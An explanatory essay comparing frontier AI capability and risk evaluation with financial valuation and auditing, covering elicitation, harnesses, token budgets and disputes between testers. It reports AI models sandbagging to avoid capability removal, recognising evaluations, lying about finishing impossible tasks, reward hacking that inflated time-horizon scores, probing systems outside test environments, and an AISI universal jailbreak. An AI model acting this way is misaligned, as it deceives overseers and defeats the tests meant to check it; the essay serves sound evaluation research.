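# How AI developers, outside evaluators and governments can agree on methods for evaluating capability and risk

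## Who tests frontier AI models and what a test result consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them test them before and after release. Nonprofits and government institutes also test them, and their results often differ from the companies' results and from each other. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold it had set as an early warning (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had seen Anthropic's private figures, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

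### The four parties

Anthropic is the developer in this dispute, meaning the company that trains and releases the model. A developer tests mainly to inform its decision about release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the routine as testing, fixing, testing again and then deciding whether to release. If a developer finds that a model is very good at hacking or biology, it may make the model refuse certain requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer may disclose that or postpone the release.

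Outside evaluators, such as METR, are organisations other than the developer or the government that test a model or review the developer's evidence. They want to check independently, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see, for as long as the developer allows. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its public release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Arrangements for closer access are only now starting, such as Anthropic's plan to give the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's.

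Government testers are public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They assess how a new model could affect national security, such as how much of an attack on a company's network it could carry out, and they usually have no power to penalize anyone. Through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union have combined their methods in a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

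A regulator uses tests to enforce rules, and it can demand information, order changes or fine a developer. It needs stronger evidence than a developer does, because a developer can hold back a model on a suspicion, while a regulator has to defend its finding against a legal challenge. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility.

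### One test, part by part

In one kind of task that government testers use, a model has to break into a simulated company network (a cyber range) and retrieve a particular file. The task is agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools instead of answering one question. The headline result might be "20% solved", a figure that depends on at least eight choices.

A test result should specify the model version, because a brand name alone does not identify it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers record the version, the architecture if they know it, and whether the model has had further training for a special purpose. Even these details may not be enough. The International Network warns that different companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example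 after compressing it or with a lower limit on how much text it can take in.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and other protections around a model. With them on, the model may refuse to attack anything, in which case the score doesn't measure its skill. Testers who want to measure skill turn the safeguards off, but the model may then start probing systems outside the test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that after broadly similar incidents, Anthropic hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access.

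The harness is the software around the model. It consists of prompts, memory, retries, the logic that determines what happens after each step, and tools, which for this task might be a command line and a network scanner. A break-in takes many steps, and a model that loses track of what it found an hour ago will fail for a reason that has little to do with hacking skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges with a harness that condenses the earlier part of a long session and keeps what matters. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and produce (a token is a word or a piece of one). Elicitation means setting all this up so that the model performs at its best, and two competent teams can do it very differently.

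A person, a program or another model then grades each attempt. On the cyber range, a program can check whether the file is the right one. A task such as writing an attack plan needs a judge with a marking guide. If that judge is a model, the International Network wants evaluators to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Carro and colleagues add that the judge should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to overrate output from their own family.

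The number of attempts and the scoring rule can change the reported score more than a reader would guess. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of getting the file on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average success rate is then 10%. Under pass@10, which credits a task if any of ten attempts succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Under a rule that requires success in most of the ten attempts, it scores close to zero. All three scores are correct. The average describes a typical attempt, pass@10 describes what an attacker who keeps trying can get, and the majority rule matters to someone who needs the model to succeed every time.

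### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The cyber range with safeguards off is a capability test, because it is meant to measure what the model can do. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and a safeguard test measures how well the protections hold against somebody trying to get round them. Results from one kind of test are poor evidence for another. For example, a refusal to attack the network spoils a capability test but is a success in a safeguard test.

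Propensity is the hardest of these to measure. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) by setting up situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or train the skill away. GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly, scoring 100% on both sets of questions and 99.6% on a further task. OpenAI, which reports these results, adds that in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), against 0% in the comparison runs. The model may therefore have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Such evaluation awareness can easily change how a model chooses to act, but it casts less doubt on a success in a capability test, because recognising the test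 does not help a model break into a network that is beyond its ability.

### From score to decision

Getting from a test score to a decision involves two intermediate claims. The first is a capability claim, about what a model can do under stated conditions. The second is a risk claim, about how likely and how severe harm is, given that capability, the safeguards and the people or systems involved. Each step, from score to capability claim to risk claim to decision, requires additional premises.

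A test score supports a claim about capability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. Ryan relays an example that Anthropic gave in November 2026, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals but leaves a person in crisis without help. Capability tests have a similar problem. Coding and mathematics are easy to grade automatically, and they are also the fields in which training against automatic checks has brought large gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR added tasks that call for judgement and asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from coding scores that the models could do that part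 of a researcher's job.

A score gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because a genuine success proves that the model can do at least that much. A failure proves only that the model failed with that harness and budget. A ceiling, the most the model could do under any set-up, is much harder to establish. Even if testers improve the harness and raise the budget until the score stops rising, somebody may later build a better harness. When AISI raised the token budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe a score like that as performance under that harness and budget, not as a measured ceiling.

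Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are real. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which it predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI reports that without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

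Suppose a developer and a government tester look at the same cyber-range result: with safeguards off, one attempt in ten reaches the file, at $200 an attempt. They agree on the score and on the capability claim that the model can sometimes break into a network like this one. The developer calls the risk low because nine attempts in ten fail and the public version refuses such work. The tester replies that an attacker can retry, so a success costs $2,000 on average, which plenty of criminals can afford, and that experts can get past refusals.

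The figures in that example are invented, but the tester's worry about refusals has a real precedent. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. This does not yet show that the tester is right, because on a real network nine noisy failures may alert the defenders before the tenth attempt, and a cyber-range score does not show how often that would happen. OpenAI says testers can miss how severe a problem is if they attack too weakly, or overstate it if their budget is too generous.

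The middle of the chain can contain many claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered main claims about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), two of them with four sub-claims each, before it gives an overall assessment of risk. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic's own list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. A reviewer who accepts seven of the eight claims can still reject the overall assessment.

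### Four kinds of disagreement

Disputes between testers come in four kinds, and one dispute can contain several of them.

1. The parties tested different objects: another version of the model, another provider, safeguards on instead of off. Dates matter here too. Anthropic's August statement was about models as of mid-July, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the situation three months later. A reader who sets the two headline figures side by side is comparing different things.

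2. The parties tested the same object by different methods, with another harness, token budget, grader or scoring rule. The 13 hours and the 6 hours for GPT-5.4 differ only in which successes METR counted.

3. The parties read the same result differently. From figures in Anthropic's private report METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The private version was itself less sure than the public one and conceded that Anthropic might plausibly exceed the factor of 2 overall, as Brinsa reports. The later assessment met the same difficulty. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The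 philosopher Toby Ord gets about 1.4 from those scores, because he treats part of the rise as a one-off jump from a much bigger training run. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its line, 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, on the strength of the current pace and of what it expects from its next models.

4. The parties tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose the developer and the government tester settle every question about the cyber range and agree that a release has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to a serious attack within a year. The developer, with a rival about to launch, may find that acceptable. The tester, whose government would have to deal with the attack, may not, and no further run on the range would bring them together.

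## Why a capability claim is harder to verify than a financial valuation

Accountants, auditors and appraisers also disagree about numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the value of a company whose shares never trade. Finance has written procedures for such disagreements, and people who want better checks on AI developers borrow from them. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor for AI auditors modelled on the American body that supervises financial auditors. But the financial procedures can only partly be applied to AI, because they depend on prices, records and dates that have no good equivalent in a test of an AI model.

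### How finance checks a contested value

Company accounts often have to state an asset's fair value. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13), part of the accounting rules that companies follow in much of the world, defines fair value as the price the company would receive for the asset in an orderly sale on the measurement date. Fair value depends on what buyers in general would pay, so a company can't report a higher value just because it plans to keep the asset.

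Suppose a company owns shares in a listed airline, a bond that rarely trades and a stake in a private start-up. IFRS 13 sorts the inputs to their valuation into three levels. A Level 1 input is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market. The airline shares have one, and the company must use it unadjusted, with narrow exceptions. Level 2 covers other observable inputs, such as the prices of similar bonds. Level 3 inputs are unobservable, like the start-up's sales five years from now, and the company must estimate them using the assumptions that buyers would make, including their allowance for risk. A valuation that uses inputs from several levels is classified by the lowest-level input that significantly affects the result. One important guess about sales therefore puts the whole valuation of the start-up in Level 3, however well documented the rest is.

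IFRS 13 settles some disputes by rule. A company with a huge block of airline shares must value it at the quoted price times the number of shares, even if selling them all would depress the price. A company valuing a stake in a start-up has more discretion. If several methods give different values, it considers whether the range is reasonable and picks the point in it that best represents fair value. But if it bought the stake at fair value and later uses a method with unobservable inputs, it must calibrate the method to reproduce the purchase price as of the day it bought the stake.

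An auditor then has to decide whether the figure is acceptable. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for this. Its *AS 2501* gives the auditor three approaches, which can be combined. Suppose the company reports its stake in the start-up at $40 million.

1. The auditor can test the company's process, meaning its methods, data and significant assumptions. An assumption is usually significant if a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, or if management could easily bend it. Where the company's own methods gave very different answers, the auditor has to find out why it chose this one.

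2. The auditor can form an independent estimate from some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions. It may be a range, say $30 million to $36 million, provided that the range contains only reasonable outcomes and has enough evidence behind it.

3. The auditor can look at later events. If another investor buys start-up shares two months afterwards at a price that implies $33 million for the stake, that is evidence against the $40 million, but only to the extent that the sale reflects conditions on the measurement date. The longer the gap, the more likely it is that something has changed.

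Auditors who use these routes can still be biased. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that they may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

All three routes have counterparts in AI testing. METR took the first when it examined Anthropic's private figures, AISI takes the second when it runs its own cyber range, and an incident after release can serve as the later event in the third.

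American property appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Valuation Process* (2024) lists twelve controlling steps in these standards, nine of which come before the appraiser collects any data. Those nine fix, among other things, the intended use of the opinion, the definition of value, the effective date, the property and any hypothetical conditions. Two appraisers who have agreed on all of these can't end up arguing about different objects, as AI testers often do. After collecting the data, the appraiser reconciles the quality and quantity of the information.

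The Missouri Division of Professional Registration's *A Guide to Understanding a Residential Appraisal* explains that a home appraiser considers what comparable houses sold for and, where applicable, what the building would cost to build or what rent it could earn, and then reconciles the results into one opinion of value. Suppose five recent nearby sales point to $410,000, while the cost method, which relies on a rough guess for wear and tear, points to $450,000. A good appraiser would lean heavily on the sales and explain why. Under the International Valuation Standards, a valuer who gets widely different results should find out why, and simply weighting them together is generally inappropriate.

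When appraisers work for opposing sides, a contract can specify how to settle their disagreement. A shareholders' agreement may let each side name an appraiser and bring in a third if the two values differ by more than, say, 10%. In one common version, the parties average the two closest values, so appraisals of $40 million, $70 million and $48 million give a price of $44 million. Under other contracts, a single independent expert, often an accountant, decides the value, and both sides agree in advance to accept it unless there is fraud or an obvious error. This ends the dispute even if the value is wrong. Splitting the difference works because the parties are dividing money. If one tester concludes that a model can plan a serious attack and another concludes that it can't, the people deciding whether to release it have no useful midpoint to choose.

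### What capability claims lack

A financial valuation is stated in money, and a dollar means the same thing in every report, but test scores have no common unit. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* points out that 90% on a test may be excellent or merely good, and that comparing two models gives a noisy ranking but shows little about either model's capability in absolute terms. A human baseline helps somewhat, but it matters whether the humans were experts or undergraduates and whether they had enough time. METR's time horizon is about as close as the field has come to a unit, but it is expressed in hours of human work on METR's own tasks.

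Without a unit, testers compare each model with earlier ones. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) than baselines such as GPT-5.4. *Scheming research*, Apollo's summary of its assessments, gives the same conclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, against a newer set of baselines. Each of these findings can be right even if risk keeps rising from model to model. If every model were 10% riskier than the one before, and testers didn't count 10% as substantial, the risk would nearly double after seven new models without any report of a substantial increase.

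Capability claims also have no market price to serve as a Level 1 input, since nobody trades in the ability to break into a company network. Completed runs on a cyber range are observable, and evaluators can use them roughly as an appraiser uses sales of similar houses. But a claim about real attacks also needs assumptions about how patient the attackers are and how alert the defenders are, and these are mostly unobservable. Because the lowest-level significant input sets the level of the whole valuation, nearly every risk claim about a frontier model would fall in Level 3.

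Financial records are hard to fake because they exist in several places. In double-entry bookkeeping, a sale appears twice in the seller's books, for instance as income and as cash received, and the two entries must balance. The customer and the bank also keep records, and an auditor can ask them to confirm the sale. To invent a sale, a company has to deceive or recruit outsiders. The logs of an AI test, however, stay with whoever ran the test and whoever hosts the model, which may be the same company. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether somebody softened or withheld negative findings. Even when a developer grants deeper access, it can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The researchers don't think an audit that could rule out material deception by the developer is feasible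 yet.

An AI model can change after it is evaluated without any outward sign. Financial valuations have less of this problem because the asset mostly stays the same. An airline's ordinary shares are interchangeable, and a house that has changed since its appraisal looks different. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers may have a commercial reason to swap versions, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like best. The paper suggests giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model but would let evaluators check that the public is getting the version they tested.

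The system that evaluators test can differ from the one released even if no one deliberately swaps them. Apollo tested a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5, a saved state of the model close to the final one. AISI found its universal jailbreak in one configuration of the safeguards, and OpenAI then updated them several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it then received had a configuration problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they are no longer met.

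Finally, many valuations can be checked on a settlement date, when a bond matures, an option expires or a house sells. A claim that a model can't do something has no such date, and even a later success may not clearly refute it. Suppose a tester reports in March that a model can't complete a certain attack, and in September somebody builds a better harness that lets the same model complete it. The March claim was wrong if the tester meant what the model could do under the best possible set-up, but right if the tester meant what anyone could get out of it at the time. An auditor counts a later event only as far as it reflects conditions on the measurement date, and so would first have to know which of the two the tester meant.

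Risk claims are even harder to verify, because the harm is usually rare. If a developer puts the chance of a serious attack at one in a thousand per year and a government tester puts it at one in a hundred, a year without an attack has a probability of 99.9% on the developer's estimate and 99% on the tester's. Such a year favours the developer's estimate by a factor of about 1.01, which shouldn't change anyone's mind.

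### How testing interferes with itself

A model's score depends on how well the tester elicits its capabilities, so a low score partly reflects the tester's work. In a property valuation, by contrast, the size of the house doesn't depend on the appraiser's effort.

Publishing a test also changes what later scores on it mean, because developers can train for it. A house seller who knows how the appraiser works can repaint the front door but can't change what the neighbours' houses sold for. The most obvious problem is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a problem that remains even if no questions leak, because the developer can still train for the published types of task and neglect the rest.

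They model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task has a weight for its relevance to society, and the evaluator wants the model with the highest weighted average score but knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator moves first by announcing how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then picks the model it expects to get the best published score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that omits any of the possible tasks, there are tasks and weights that leave society with a worse model than it could have had.

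If the evaluator keeps its task list secret and scores the model on one task drawn from it at random, the developer's best response is the model with the highest expected score, given its beliefs about which task will come up. Society's loss, compared with the best model available, is at most 4 × B × TV. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any single task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and society's weights, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4. This bound is loose, and at a distance of 0.25 it provides no information, since the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

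A score from a single task is also very noisy. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but it shows the developer more of the task list each time. If the developer's initial beliefs match society's weights, the bound on the loss after t rounds is 4 × B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With B = 1, 1,000 tasks and ten of them used each week, the bound is 0.36 after ten weeks and passes 1 in week 34, when it no longer guarantees anything. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can recover the loss over time if it keeps adding newly discovered tasks.

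The argument for keeping test tasks secret depends on what the developer believes. Secrecy works best when the developer knows of more tasks than the evaluator does and suspects that the evaluator knows them too. A developer that correctly guesses a narrow secret list will train for it as if it were public.

Secrecy also makes evaluations less credible. Manheim accepts that tests for auditing may have to stay private so that developers can't cheat, but notes that this makes the methods less transparent to the public and policymakers. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

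The developer has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues say a privacy problem exists when one party needs something the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem exists when this happens in both directions. Developers have reasons to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its architecture, its training data and the details of its safeguards. An evaluator may need several of these, along with a version of the model without safeguards. The evaluator also guards its questions and sometimes its methods and metrics.

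In practice the evaluator often has the weaker position, because every question it sends to the model passes through the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully held-out one. They judge that current arrangements don't protect evaluators adequately, and they look to cryptography and special hardware for ways to run a secret test on a secret model.

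Financial auditors also see confidential documents, but asking a bank for a balance doesn't use it up, and a reader of the accounts can usually learn how the auditor checked it. Unlike ordinary accounts, some AI test material, such as questions about cyberattacks or weapons, has to stay secret because it may help an attacker. The evaluator may therefore have to withhold the evidence that would convince a sceptical reader.

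### What a clean result is worth

Many important tests look for a hidden problem, such as a tendency to sandbag, and find nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the problem seemed beforehand and how often the test would have caught it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden problem, and the test for it never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the problem. A test that detects half of these cases passes 950 models, of which 50 (5.3%) have the problem. A test that detects 90% passes 910, of which 10 (1.1%) have it. In general, if the prior probability is p and the detection rate is d, the probability that a model has the problem after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

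| Detection rate | Remaining probability from a prior of 10% | Remaining probability from a prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Two reviewers can therefore accept the same clean result, agree on how good the test is and still disagree widely about how likely the model is to have the capability. A second test helps only if it can catch models that the first misses. If a test detects half of the models that have the capability, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 5.3%. A clean result from a second, independent test that is equally sensitive lowers it to 2.7%, but if both tests miss the same models, it stays at 5.3%.

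Auditors routinely calculate the chance that a random check will miss a problem. If 50 of a company's 1,000 invoices are fake and the auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of missing every fake is below 5%. The auditor can work that out because the invoices form a complete list and a fake is as likely to be picked as any other invoice. A tester has no complete list of the situations in which a model might misbehave. Testers can estimate a detection rate by planting problems in models and counting how many the test finds, but problems that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

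Unlike an invoice, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. If a model with a hidden problem behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the detection rate falls, possibly to zero, but the result looks as clean as before.

Apollo's sandbagging tests show how hard it is to tell whether a model has deliberately underperformed. The tests can catch this behaviour. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's testing that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. It scored 99.6% even on the task that gave it an incentive to stay below 50%, but 52% of those samples showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, and the model sometimes called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval" in its reasoning.

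In the other 48% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed no clear sign that it recognised the test. Even if every wrong answer fell among these samples, the model would still have been right in about 99% of them. If it had behaved well only when it recognised the test, and had always written down that it did, its score should have dropped on these samples, but it did not. This is real evidence in the model's favour, but it is weaker than it looks because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, and it may have done so in many of these samples.

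In 22.1% of samples across Apollo's tests in the same assessment, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The figure was 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex, so the problem is growing. Yet GPT-5.5 also lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, so any awareness of being tested did not make it look well behaved on every test. I expect such tests still catch careless misbehaviour more reliably than the strategic misbehaviour they were built to detect.

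Safeguard tests have the same weakness even when the model isn't scheming. OpenAI reports that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its outside testing campaigns. This shows that the repairs worked against attacks people had already found. AISI's universal jailbreak had taken experts six hours to develop, and a reader would want to know how likely another six hours would be to produce a new one against the final version.

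### Hard valuations and easy capability claims

Even with the advantages described so far, financial experts can reach very different valuations. In 2013 Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake bought out the computer maker Dell for $13.75 a share. Some shareholders thought that was too little and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to determine the fair value. Their expert put it at $28.61 a share and the company's expert at $12.68. Both used discounted cash flow, a standard method that adds up a company's expected future cash flows after reducing each one to reflect how distant and risky it is. One figure was more than double the other, a difference of about $28 billion for the whole company.

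The judge built his own discounted cash flow model and in 2016 set the value at $17.62, giving no weight to the price the buyers had paid. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision in 2017. It held that the sale process and the market evidence deserved heavy weight, and sent the case back, allowing him to adopt the deal price.

The experts in the Dell case had a common unit, audited accounts, a fixed date and a traded share, yet they disagreed by more than many AI testers do. Forecasts of a company's cash are Level 3 inputs, the accounting category for inputs that can't be observed in a market, and they are as uncertain as that suggests. Finance did have a market price to fall back on and a court that could impose an answer, though the courts needed two attempts to agree on how much the market price should count.

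Some capability claims, though, are easier to verify than almost any valuation. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step, regardless of whether the model was honest or knew it was being tested. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem's name suggests. A tester can check a claimed exploit by running it on a fresh copy of the target software and seeing whether it breaks in. OpenAI lists many cyber tasks among those where success is easy to verify. AISI's jailbreak is another example, since it was enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

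These are all claims that something is possible, and one good demonstration proves them. It is harder to verify that a model can't do something, that it won't, or that nobody will get past its safeguards. The exploit is fairly compared with the quoted share price, and the safety claim with the start-up valuation or the Dell forecast. Hard cases are still easier to settle in finance, mostly because valuers can learn from later transactions and someone has the authority to decide on an answer that binds the parties.

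OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to write a capability claim into a contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

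That definition supplies the missing unit, but it measures profit rather than capability. A very popular product with modest abilities could earn the required profits, and a far more capable system might not if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The definition also still requires judgement. If the test is whether systems are able to generate the profits, someone has to forecast those profits before they arrive, which makes the capability claim a Level 3 valuation.

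In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's role resembles that of an expert appointed under a commercial contract, but its question is harder. An accountant who determines the price of a company knows what a price is, whereas the announcement gave no definition of AGI and no test for the panel to apply. The companies also limited how much depended on the panel's decision by setting end dates for some of Microsoft's rights, although the AGI claim itself had no deadline. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products ran to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

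## Experiments that change one part of a test at a time

When two testers report different scores for the same model, they can often find the cause themselves by keeping the model and tasks fixed, changing one part of the set-up and measuring how far the score moves. They may be able to test the effect of a different grader or a smaller budget without running the model again, by re-scoring the transcripts they already have.

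Every run has to use the same checkpoint of the model. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the cyber range Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, although no model had solved it before. Two testers who each wrote "Mythos Preview" in their reports could have disagreed only because they tested different checkpoints.

### The token budget

AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. For a model that had completed 10 steps, the 59% gain that OpenAI relays would mean about 6 more. But 59% is the largest gain, not the average, and results at the largest token budgets can rest on few runs. In a later chart for the same range, AISI averaged 15 runs each for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 each up to 100 million.

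AISI also ran a more controlled experiment on a wider set of tasks, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), using the same harness throughout and budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted every task ten times. In half of the attempts, it was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other half it got a neutral acknowledgement. The transcripts show when a model first got the answer right, so the researchers could calculate the score at any smaller budget without a new run.

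| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

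The gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. Testers already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, so a further increase did little. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, however, increased success rates on them by about 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Both results can be right, but a tester who quoted only one could argue that budgets matter a lot for software tasks or that they hardly matter.

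The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the gain varied so much between models that McFadyen and colleagues report an average of 11.7 plus or minus 11.0. They also counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Hackers get that kind of feedback because an exploit either works or fails, but people working on real research questions do not.

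More tokens didn't help every model on The Last Ones either. Three of the five models in this analysis were still improving at the largest budget. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't complete the rest of the attack, and so had Mythos Preview, which was already completing a high share of the steps.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, found a similar split between attack and defence. It applied lower budgets to runs that had already finished. Larger budgets brought more successes on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but no meaningful improvement on the defensive benchmark BOTS v1. This method needs no new runs and compares each run with a shortened version of itself. However, a model told that its budget is small may plan differently, and a shortened transcript can't show what it would have done.

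The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to progress. The Decoder reports that the time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raises the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the estimated doubling time falls from 67–91 days to 40–50 days. Two institutes that used different fixed budgets for years could therefore disagree about how fast models are improving, as well as how capable they are.

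### The harness

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness had one particular feature, called compaction. When a session fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, compaction replaces the earlier part with a summary. OpenAI concludes that testing without compaction would understate what certain models can do.

Two other experiments found that compaction reduced performance. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested the parts of a small coding harness one by one on ProgramBench, where a model has to produce whole software repositories. Compaction lowered the score by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the models needed details that the summaries lost. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the strongest summarising model preserved success on only 68.5% of tasks, and the average was 56.7%. This second result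 overstates the damage because the benchmark contains only tasks that the model had already solved without compaction. The score could therefore only fall, and if some of those successes were lucky, a rerun without compaction would have lost them too.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) suggests how these findings fit together. One of its two coding harnesses shortens old results, but only once the context window starts to fill. That harness brought large gains when space in the window was tight and made little difference when there was plenty. Testers who want to know whether compaction explains a gap should first check whether the window started to fill during their sessions.

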